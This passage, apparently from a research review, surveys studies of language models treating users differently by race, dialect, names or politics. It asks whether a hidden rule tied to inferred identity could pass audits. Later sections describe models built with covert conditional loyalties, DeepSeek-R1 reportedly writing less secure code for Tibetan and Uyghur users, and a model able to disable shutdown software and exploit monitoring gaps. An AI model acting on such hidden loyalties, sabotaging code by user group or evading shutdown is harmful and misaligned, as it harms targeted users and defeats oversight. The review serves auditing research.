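Tonneau and colleagues tested something closer to her case. They reran expanded versions of the medical, legal and salary questions after conversations by Black and White Americans, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from PRISM and from a second collection in which users had started from the same first message, which keeps the topic more consistent. The conversations changed the answers, but in almost the same way for both groups, so the answers were close to equal on average.

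The near-equality doesn't rule out a planted rule, though, because the models answered "Black" for fewer than 2% of the prompts that included a Black user's conversation.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, did find differences after real conversations. They tested seven models on 1,666 items, including 500 of Kearney and colleagues' questions, and excluded conversations in which users stated their traits. They compared groups by age, gender and ethnicity on each of eight tasks. Nine of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference at a stricter threshold of 0.01, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. But only five conversations represented each group, and the researchers did not control their content, so one unusual conversation about religion or medicine could create an apparent difference between groups.

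To link inference to behaviour more directly, Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model separately for the user's race and checked whether its guess predicted its advice. It did in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those the guess had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by $1,239 depending on the race it had named. But the analysis appears to pool all the prompts, including those that stated the user's race, and the models seldom identified a Black user correctly without such a statement. Much of the link may therefore come from stated race. An experiment that changed the inference while keeping the prompt the same would give stronger evidence.

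### Inferred politics

Party P would be most interested in a user's politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, without naming a party. They either typed the opinions into the custom instructions, a box where users can describe themselves, or discussed the issues until ChatGPT's memory feature saved the opinions. They then opened new chats, asked eight questions on other subjects, and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

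Some of the answers closely matched the expected politics. When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border and cutting regulation. For the matching Democratic persona, it suggested adopting automatic voter registration, ending gerrymandering and investing in clean energy. Answers about climate change and recent scientific developments hardly differed.

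One question, whether voter registration should be necessary in America, resembles the running example. ChatGPT answered yes to every persona, but it mentioned problems with the current system to both Democratic personas and to neither Republican one. The omission probably has an innocent explanation, since a chatbot that tailors its answers to a user's views might leave out objections the user is unlikely to share.

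These results also depend on very few answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most of the questions only once per persona and setting, although ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They measured the overlap between the sets of words in two answers, *A* and *B*, using the Jaccard similarity:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Word overlap is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of different words in both together. The Republican and Democratic answers from the memory accounts had an average overlap of 0.24. The Republican persona's answers using memory and those using custom instructions had an overlap of 0.23. By this measure, changing how ChatGPT received the opinions affected its answers about as much as changing the party. The border and gerrymandering answers are still informative, because word overlap doesn't measure what an answer recommends. But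 nobody can tell how much of the difference was chance without asking the same persona each question several times.

ChatGPT also did not have to pick up subtle signals, because the personas stated their opinions and left only their party to be inferred. A model can connect opposition to gun control with a preference for border security without inferring the user's party, since the two opinions often appear together in its training text. Repeating the statements ten times stored nothing in ChatGPT's memory, and the researchers had to tell it to remember the Republican persona's views on diversity programmes and vaccines.

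### Names

Names are easier to test than conversations because an auditor can change a single word, as researchers have long done in job applications to employers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with six of the company's own models in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and generated new answers as though the users had different first names. The test was realistic because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, often through its memory feature.

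A difference between two answers proves little by itself, because chatbots vary their answers anyway. In one of their examples, a user asks for "ECE" projects, and ChatGPT sometimes suggests education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If Mary gets education and John gets engineering, that looks like a stereotype, but by chance the reverse would happen equally often. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers without telling it which name had produced which, and calculated

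*H* = P(stereotypical pair) − P(reversed pair)

For gender, *H* was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was highest for open-ended requests such as writing a story. On these, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored above 2% and the others scored below 1%. Before the final stage of training, in which developers reward preferred answers, the models' scores were roughly 3 to 12 times higher. GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, including their accuracy and completeness, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

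The findings on race are less reliable than those on gender. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters, but the correlation was 0.67 for comparisons between Black and White users and 0.34 for those between Hispanic and White users. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping names misses any bias linked to how people write or what they write about. When they supplied the name through custom instructions, the prompt also included OpenAI's standard statement that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which probably reduced the effect of names.

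Party P's assistant could easily pass this kind of audit. Eloundou and colleagues examined nine domains separately, and none of them was politics or elections. A rule that affected only questions about voter registration would barely change the average across a random sample of chats.

Later studies have also found small effects from names. Tonneau and colleagues put about 600 first names into as many as a million prompts per task and name list, and the average answers for Black and White names were nearly equal. When Weeber and colleagues put a name in the system prompt, only 1 of their 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. Some gaps are larger. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Nghiem and colleagues in which salary recommendations varied by up to 5% between groups.

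How often a model infers race from a name again limits what the null results can show. GPT-5.2 inferred that users with typically Black names were Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 4.7% to 11.2%. If a model makes this inference for only one in ten such users, a name test will show about a tenth of any difference that depends on it.

### Hiring with realistic detail

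Bias can also go undetected when a prompt is short and simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting, which copied earlier audits, interview rates barely differed between groups.

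The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any model was 12 points.

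Any gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size after it was removed. The paper doesn't identify another cause. An auditor testing only for discrimination against Black applicants would have passed all of these models.

The results also varied unpredictably with the format. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Party P's assistant might likewise give a harmless reason for a short answer, or no reason.

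Another of their experiments used a cue that the student in the running example also gives. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have mostly White students. The open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, even though no résumé stated the applicant's race.

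Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so the model might have been responding to prestige or something else. To check this, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' activations, with a method similar to the one Yan and colleagues used. From separate, artificial examples, they found the direction *v* that best separated Black from White people. Instead of deleting the signal along *v*, they moved it to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups, which changes the activations *h* to

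*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h* − *b*)*v*

This makes every applicant racially neutral along that direction. They did the same for gender. The college gap became very small, as did the gaps in the other realistic tests, which were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. A direction learned from other examples would be unlikely to remove a preference based only on a college's prestige, so this is fairly good evidence that the models connected the colleges with race and that the connection affected their decisions.

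In these tests, the applicant has the trait and the user is the employer. A chatbot might treat a user with the trait differently from an applicant with it. Still, an auditor of party P's assistant should test it with the civic group's actual system prompt and website text, since a bare question about registration could miss a difference that appears only in use.

### Products that use such inferences openly

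Evaluating ChatGPT's age prediction requires two error rates, because a single accuracy figure would hide the different consequences of its two kinds of mistake. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error, but a teenager mistaken for an adult misses the protections for teenagers and has no reason to complain.

Llama's failure with the older users in Zaman and Garimella's study is some reason for concern, but it doesn't give an error rate for OpenAI's system, which uses more than the chat text.

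There is less evidence about what personalisation does to users over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and neither for a control group. People in the first two groups noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions or regret more of what they had shared.

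A few outcomes did differ. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group was, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise at that point, and the researchers suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. At the end of the study, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group was, by 0.29 standard deviations.

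The chatbots in this Google DeepMind study used only what participants had told them and were not instructed to speculate further. The study therefore did not test the effects of inferred attributes, and Akbulut and colleagues call this "an important gap". People who have filled in a survey know what the chatbot might use and can object if it gets something wrong. The student asking how to register can't correct the assistant, because she doesn't know that it has guessed her age and race.

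## Why can a model treat a stated identity well and an implied one badly?

GPT-4 described African Americans in uniformly positive terms when researchers asked about them directly, but it associated uniformly negative traits with the writers of tweets in African American English when race wasn't mentioned. This is probably mainly because developers train models to be careful about named races and do much less about dialect. But in some studies, naming people's identity made their treatment worse.

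### The matched-guise test

African American English, also called African American Vernacular English, is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. A speaker might say "I be so happy" about something that happens regularly, where standard American English uses "I am so happy".

In a matched-guise test, listeners hear the same content in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Any difference in the ratings must come from the dialect. Researchers have tested landlords in a similar way by telephone. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation, and put them into sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible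 next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the score is an average log ratio:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [P(*x* | *aᵢ*) / P(*x* | *sᵢ*)]

Here *aᵢ* is the prompt with the *i*-th tweet in African American English, and *sᵢ* is the same prompt with the translation. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first prompt and 1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

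Hofmann and colleagues took the adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought best described various ethnic groups. This let them compare models with people. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits the models associated with the dialect were more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any of the studies, and were closest to the 1933 answers. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the strongest associations for three of the models. But when the researchers asked about African Americans by name, four of the five models gave more positive traits than people had in any of the studies.

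African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models associated its speakers less with jobs in general, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a single text from the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

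These figures show that dialect alone can change a decision, but they don't predict what a deployed system would do, since no court would decide a case on one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded negatively to any non-standard text. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, and each of the eight features of African American English that they tested separately evoked the stereotypes. Because people who speak differently often write about different things too, they also ran tests with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and the results were consistent with those from the translated pairs.

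### Larger models, human feedback and newer models

Larger models were more prejudiced against African American English than smaller ones, even though they predicted text in the dialect better and expressed less prejudice when race was named.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of training on human feedback (rewarding the answers that people prefer) by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored how favourable each model's strongest associations were on a scale from −2 to 2.

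| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English, race not named | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Gap | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The gap grew by about half, almost entirely because the model became more positive about the named group. The slight improvement for the dialect could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger prejudice against the dialect, but the increase in their own comparison was not significant (*p* = 0.3). GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

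Newer models still judge African American English harshly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional when it was in the dialect, by 77 percentage points on average. The hiring result is more informative, because whether a text sounds professional depends partly on whether it is in standard English. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable, by 31 points on average, and 16 were less likely to call the writer intelligent. The hiring figure is based on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg wrote by applying known features of the dialect, but the difference was still significant for 14 of the models.

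When Törnberg tested names, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average. Karvonen and Marks found a similar preference when they gave models realistic hiring prompts. Neither a name nor a dialect states a person's race, so the difference isn't simply between stated and implied identity. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. Anyone can spot a problem by comparing a model's scores for "Lakisha" and "Emily", while a bias against a way of writing is easier to miss. The correction also seems narrow, since 18 of the 19 models rated people with the same typically Black names as less self-disciplined.

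### When naming the identity makes things worse

In the research so far, models treated people better when told their race. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found the reverse for refusals. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from their opening words. In some versions, the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

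Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusals, out of 2,201 prompts in each version, were as follows.

| | Identity stated, in standard English | No identity stated |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (African American English) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singlish) |

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating a Black identity sets off safety filters, and that dialect works as a "jailbreak" around them. Their statistical model put the probability of refusal in dialect at close to zero. In the raw figures, however, Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in standard English with no stated identity, so this dialect did not get around the filters. Singlish was the only dialect in which Gemma refused less often than in standard English.

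Most of the increase also came from stating any identity at all. Stating a White identity raised refusals by 16 points, and stating a Black one raised them by a further 8. The 8-point difference is the best evidence of unequal treatment, because those two prompts differ by a single word.

It's also doubtful that safety filters caused the refusals. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, 98% were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as a request for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reply to half a sentence from Wikipedia. Only 38 were outright refusals, and stating a White identity produced more of them (15) than stating a Black one (7). Users who said they were Black did get more unnecessary requests for clarification, which is worse service but only weak evidence that the word "Black" triggers a safety rule.

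The answers in dialect were also somewhat less sanitised. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to estimate the probability that a text portrays its subject negatively, then subtracted the original Wikipedia text's estimate. Answers scored 0.023 higher when users didn't state their identity. Among users who did, answers to Black users were 0.005 less negative than answers to White users. Among those who didn't, answers to African American English were 0.006 more negative than answers to standard English. The direction changed, but both differences are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1.

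In one of their examples, Gemma completed a sentence about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. differently for different users. For the user who said he was Black, it wrote that Jackson had "faced legal troubles" and resigned. For the user writing in African American English, it wrote that Jackson had later served time in prison. But it also included prison for the user who said he was White, and it included no scandal for the user writing in Singlish.

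In this study, Haq and Saldías represented the dialect with a single synthetic instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", followed by a text in standard English. They wrote the instruction with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but no native speakers wrote it. Their results therefore show how two models respond to a few conspicuous markers. A real voter who writes a whole message in her own dialect might get a different response.

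### Labels on a dialect

Naming the dialect can also increase prejudice against it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The models rated the two versions either separately or side by side, with or without a dialect label. The researchers measured the difference using Cohen's *d*, which is the average gap between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

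When the models rated tweets separately, all three rated African American English as less articulate, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7. Most of the other effects were small or medium. Nearly all the effects grew when the models compared tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by an average of 52% and exceeded 0.5 on eleven of the twelve traits, up from eight. This makes sense, because when two tweets mean the same thing, dialect is the main difference a model can use to rank them. Some other versions of Llama did not show this pattern without labels.

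Dialect labels further increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model when they compared tweets side by side, but slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues asked a different question from Hofmann and colleagues, whose results they present theirs as contradicting. Hofmann and colleagues asked what African Americans are like, without showing a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and named its dialect, without mentioning race. A model could have learned to speak well of African Americans and still rate their dialect as inarticulate.

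*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. All the models associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in their decisions. Telling a model that someone speaks a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. Developers have had strong reasons to train models not to insult Black people, and probably much weaker reasons to train them not to insult Bavarians. If so, stating someone's identity helps only when the training covered their group.

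Stated identities can also make answers less accurate. According to Haq and Saldías, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated or less proficient in English.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They told Llama 3.3 70B that the user belonged to one of 18 groups, such as teenagers, Muslims or people with PhDs, and asked it to choose between true and false answers to general questions. Its accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between groups, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy for every group. The model apparently had the same information for everyone but expressed it slightly less reliably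 for some.

This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the best and worst of 18 groups would be well above zero by chance alone. The probe results are also averages over the model's ten best attention heads (the components that combine information from different words), and averaging smooths out differences. If the finding is right, an auditor who checked only whether party P's assistant held the rule about proof of address would find nothing wrong.

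Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a second model deletes any statement of identity that doesn't affect the answer, and the main model answers the rewritten question. Across four tests and three models, this reduced the variation between groups by an average of 77%. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity worked less well, and on a test of harmful requests it increased the variation by 32%. But the deletion method can only remove what a user has stated, so it would not help the student in the running example, and they did not test implied identities.

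### What explains the difference

#### Training that reacts to identity words

The first explanation is that safety training teaches a model to be careful when it recognises a reference to race, and that the model doesn't recognise a dialect as one. The most direct evidence is from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared Llama 3 70B before and after safety training. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to negative things, such as a revolver. Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score 50%.

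Sun and colleagues examined the internal representations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. On the implicit prompts, the trained model represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the untrained one represented them about equally as colours and races. When the researchers replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports the idea that the model's safeguards start working only once it represents race. In the 70B model, using names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white" reduced biased answers to 38.5%, which fits Törnberg's finding that names can lead to favourable treatment.

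However, revolvers are often black, so some of the association may have nothing to do with people. The study also didn't test dialect. And safety training can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, RoBERTa and T5, described African Americans favorably when the group was named and their dialect unfavorably, though neither model had been trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers also remove openly racist text before training begins, but miss subtler prejudice.

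#### Scarce and hostile dialect data

Training data contains very little African American English. Deas and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. Some of what remains is mockery by people who don't speak it. Later training may add to the problem. Mire and colleagues, also cited by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models, which score answers during training on human feedback, often give standard English higher scores. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for this training contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

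This explains where the prejudice could come from and why nothing has removed it. It doesn't explain why a model would praise the named group, so it works best together with the first explanation.

#### Poorer comprehension

A model might also judge a dialect badly because it handles the dialect badly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives some evidence of this from 17,479 real tweets. Gemini translated each tweet into standard English and back again, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Six open models then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. A translation can change a tweet's meaning, so the researchers kept only the tweets for which a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, and calculated

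P(*y*(original) = *y*(standard) | *y*(original) = *y*(back-translation))

where *y* is the label. For Gemma 3 27B, this was 0.87, so the label depended on the dialect for 13% of these tweets. For Llama 3.1 70B it was 0.53, or 48% of tweets. The Llama figure probably includes some general instability, because that model often gave different labels to two versions in the same dialect.

When given the start of a tweet in African American English and two possible endings, most of the models also chose the standard English ending more often. Phi-4, for example, chose it 60% of the time. Gemma was the exception and chose the ending in African American English 63% of the time. An assistant with a tendency toward standard English might misread a question or rewrite a user's words, although the study did not test whether factual answers got worse.

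Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, connected comprehension to prejudice more directly. They showed ten open models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives describing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse.

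| Variety | Perplexity | Average score on negative adjectives, relative to standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 243 | +0.154 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.123 |
| Standard American English | 71 | 0 |
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.167 |

The models tended to judge a variety more negatively the worse they predicted it, with a correlation of 0.92. But with only four varieties, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The shifts produced by dialect were also modest, between 1.03 and 1.51 times the size of those produced by a trivial difference, such as liking red or blue.

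Poor comprehension doesn't easily explain why the models associated the two varieties with different stereotypes. For neighbours, the adjective whose probability rose most was "shady" for African American English and "foreign" for Nigerian Pidgin. Some results do look like confusion, though. For roommates who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely. Abdullah and Orji measured only probabilities, so the study doesn't show that any of these models would reject a tenant.

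Poor comprehension of a dialect probably causes some errors, such as wrong sentiment labels. The prejudice more likely comes from associations in the training text, which later training has suppressed mainly where someone names the group. The strongest evidence against poor comprehension as the cause of the prejudice is that larger models understood African American English better and were more prejudiced against it. Abdullah and Orji also cite Fleisig and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 understood minority dialects better than GPT-3.5 but stereotyped their speakers more.

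### How the two kinds of test disagree

A stated-identity audit and a cue-based audit can therefore give different answers about the same model, and neither is reliably the stricter one.

| Study | What the model did | Identity or dialect named | Cues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Described people's character | Strongest associations all positive | Strongest associations all negative |
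| Haq and Saldías, Gemma | Refused or asked for clarification | 8.2 points more often for Black than White users | 0.9 points more often for African American than standard English |
| Kondapally and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Rated tweets side by side | Strong bias against African American English | Bias in the same direction, but weaker |
| *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* | Described speakers and made decisions | Strong bias against dialect speakers | Bias in the same direction, but weaker |

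The first row is the dangerous case for an auditor who only states identities, because GPT-4 would seem to favour people it judges harshly when their identity is implied. In the second row, the same auditor would find a problem that affects only the few users who state their race. How often such an audit would miss a real difference also depends on the inference rate and the number of tests.

A matched-guise test shows that dialect changes the model's answer, but not that the model has inferred the writer's race. Llama 3.1 8B rated African American English as less articulate in Kondapally and colleagues' study, although Tonneau and colleagues found that it seldom recognises Black users from cues alone. The dialect may affect its judgement directly. The student could therefore suffer from this ordinary prejudice even if a planted rule based on inferred race were never triggered. Every model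 in Törnberg's study has a similar prejudice, so finding it in party P's assistant would be weak evidence of tampering.

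## Has a model been found or built whose hidden behaviour depends on whom it serves?

Researchers have built models whose hidden behaviour depends on whom they serve, and security testers may have found one, but none does what party P needs. Lamerton and Roger built models that are loyal to one politician and act on that loyalty only with users who seem to hold extreme views. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, may write less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs, though the evidence is disputed and nobody has shown that its developer intended this. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a deliberate loyalty in a deployed model that depends on a user's inferred race, age or class. The closest example is a speech model that misbehaves only when it hears one person's voice.

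### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open model that anyone can download and run. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, tests whether R1's code gets worse for certain customers. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and gave R1 the same tasks under different system prompts. Every prompt told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and some added an organisation, a place or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

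The researchers combined each task with 121 wordings and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the raw model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That is accurate enough for comparing averages, provided the judge model's mistakes don't depend on whom the code was for.

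R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Few users would notice such a security flaw, but they can see when R1 refuses a request. It refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 would plan the task in detail in its visible reasoning, sometimes calling Falun Gong a sensitive group, and then refuse with a one-line apology.

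In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a sign-up form, a user database and an administrator's page, but no working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the members' details. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every site. In 35% of the sites, R1 protected passwords weakly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. However, CrowdStrike gives no figures for the fan club, and it had filled the Uyghur prompt with words it already knew caused trouble, so the contrast is more an illustration than a measurement.

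### How strong the evidence is

Each wording produced 250 answers, so the Tibetan figure means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the plain prompt. For a wording picked in advance, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but with 120 wordings, about two would show such an increase by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significantly increased the flaws, but it gives an exact rate for only one wording.

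In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, the security commentator Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results. He assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were lower. The comparison is also uneven, because the Tibetan wording adds both a place and an industrial control system to the baseline, and R1 might write worse code for industrial control systems anywhere. The same system in the United States would be a fairer comparison, but CrowdStrike doesn't give that rate.

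R1's behaviour may also have little to do with China's interests. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the militant group Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would. Many governments oppose Islamic State, so R1 may simply write worse code for any group that its training text describes as dangerous or controversial. Western models might do the same. CrowdStrike sent them the same prompts but reports their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts with nothing added.

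CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the behaviour may be a side effect of training R1 to comply with Chinese regulations, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which might then lower the quality of anything it writes when those words appear. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter causes bad behaviour elsewhere, but says it lacks the information to be sure.

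If that is right, R1 doesn't have a hidden loyalty, because the regulations are public and nobody planned the insecure code. A Tibetan customer would still be just as exposed as if someone had planned it. The flaws could also spread, since a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases.

CrowdStrike's prompts also stated whom the code was for, so an ordinary stated-identity audit could have found this problem if the auditor had thought to include Tibetans. CrowdStrike didn't test indirect cues, so its evidence doesn't support Uren's conclusion that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet or other subjects that are sensitive in China. A programmer in Lhasa might never mention Tibet but still reveal a connection to it through comments in Tibetan or the addresses in a customer database. CrowdStrike could test this fairly easily by moving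 the word "Tibet" from the system prompt to the sample data.

### Replications and later models

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several experiments, none of which reproduced CrowdStrike's effect. In one, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz worked with a colleague and told R1 that it worked for a Falun Gong company that wanted to take over its industry from Chinese competitors.

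This is fairly weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. In at least one of the experiments, R1's code was vulnerable 85% of the time before the researchers added any trigger, which left little room for an increase. One reader suspected the grading was wrong, but after looking through the answers, he agreed that the code was that bad. The tasks or the grading standard must have been very different from CrowdStrike's. The researchers point out that CrowdStrike's report left out many details and that they themselves have no background in security.

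Another test by gersonkroiz is more informative because a program, rather than a language model, judged the code. The test used CyberSecEval 4, a set of coding tasks checked for known types of flaw, and found no noticeable difference between two triggers and the control. CrowdStrike's effect has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Other researchers could check it if CrowdStrike published its tasks and the rates for all 121 wordings.

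Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a later DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. These findings don't concern whether some customers get worse code.

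More recently, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Qwen3-Coder, a model from another Chinese company, Alibaba, systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. For an American defence contractor, its code was 19% more likely to be hackable. This comparison is better than CrowdStrike's in one respect, because it compares two customers rather than one customer with none. The result also fits a state's interests more closely, since few groups would be more useful for China to hack than American defence contractors.

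Similar behaviour in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba is weaker evidence of an ordinary cause than it would normally be for two companies, because both operate under the same government. That government could be a shared principal as well as the source of shared rules about training. As in CrowdStrike's tests, the prompt stated whom the code was for.

### A loyalty that depends on the user's views

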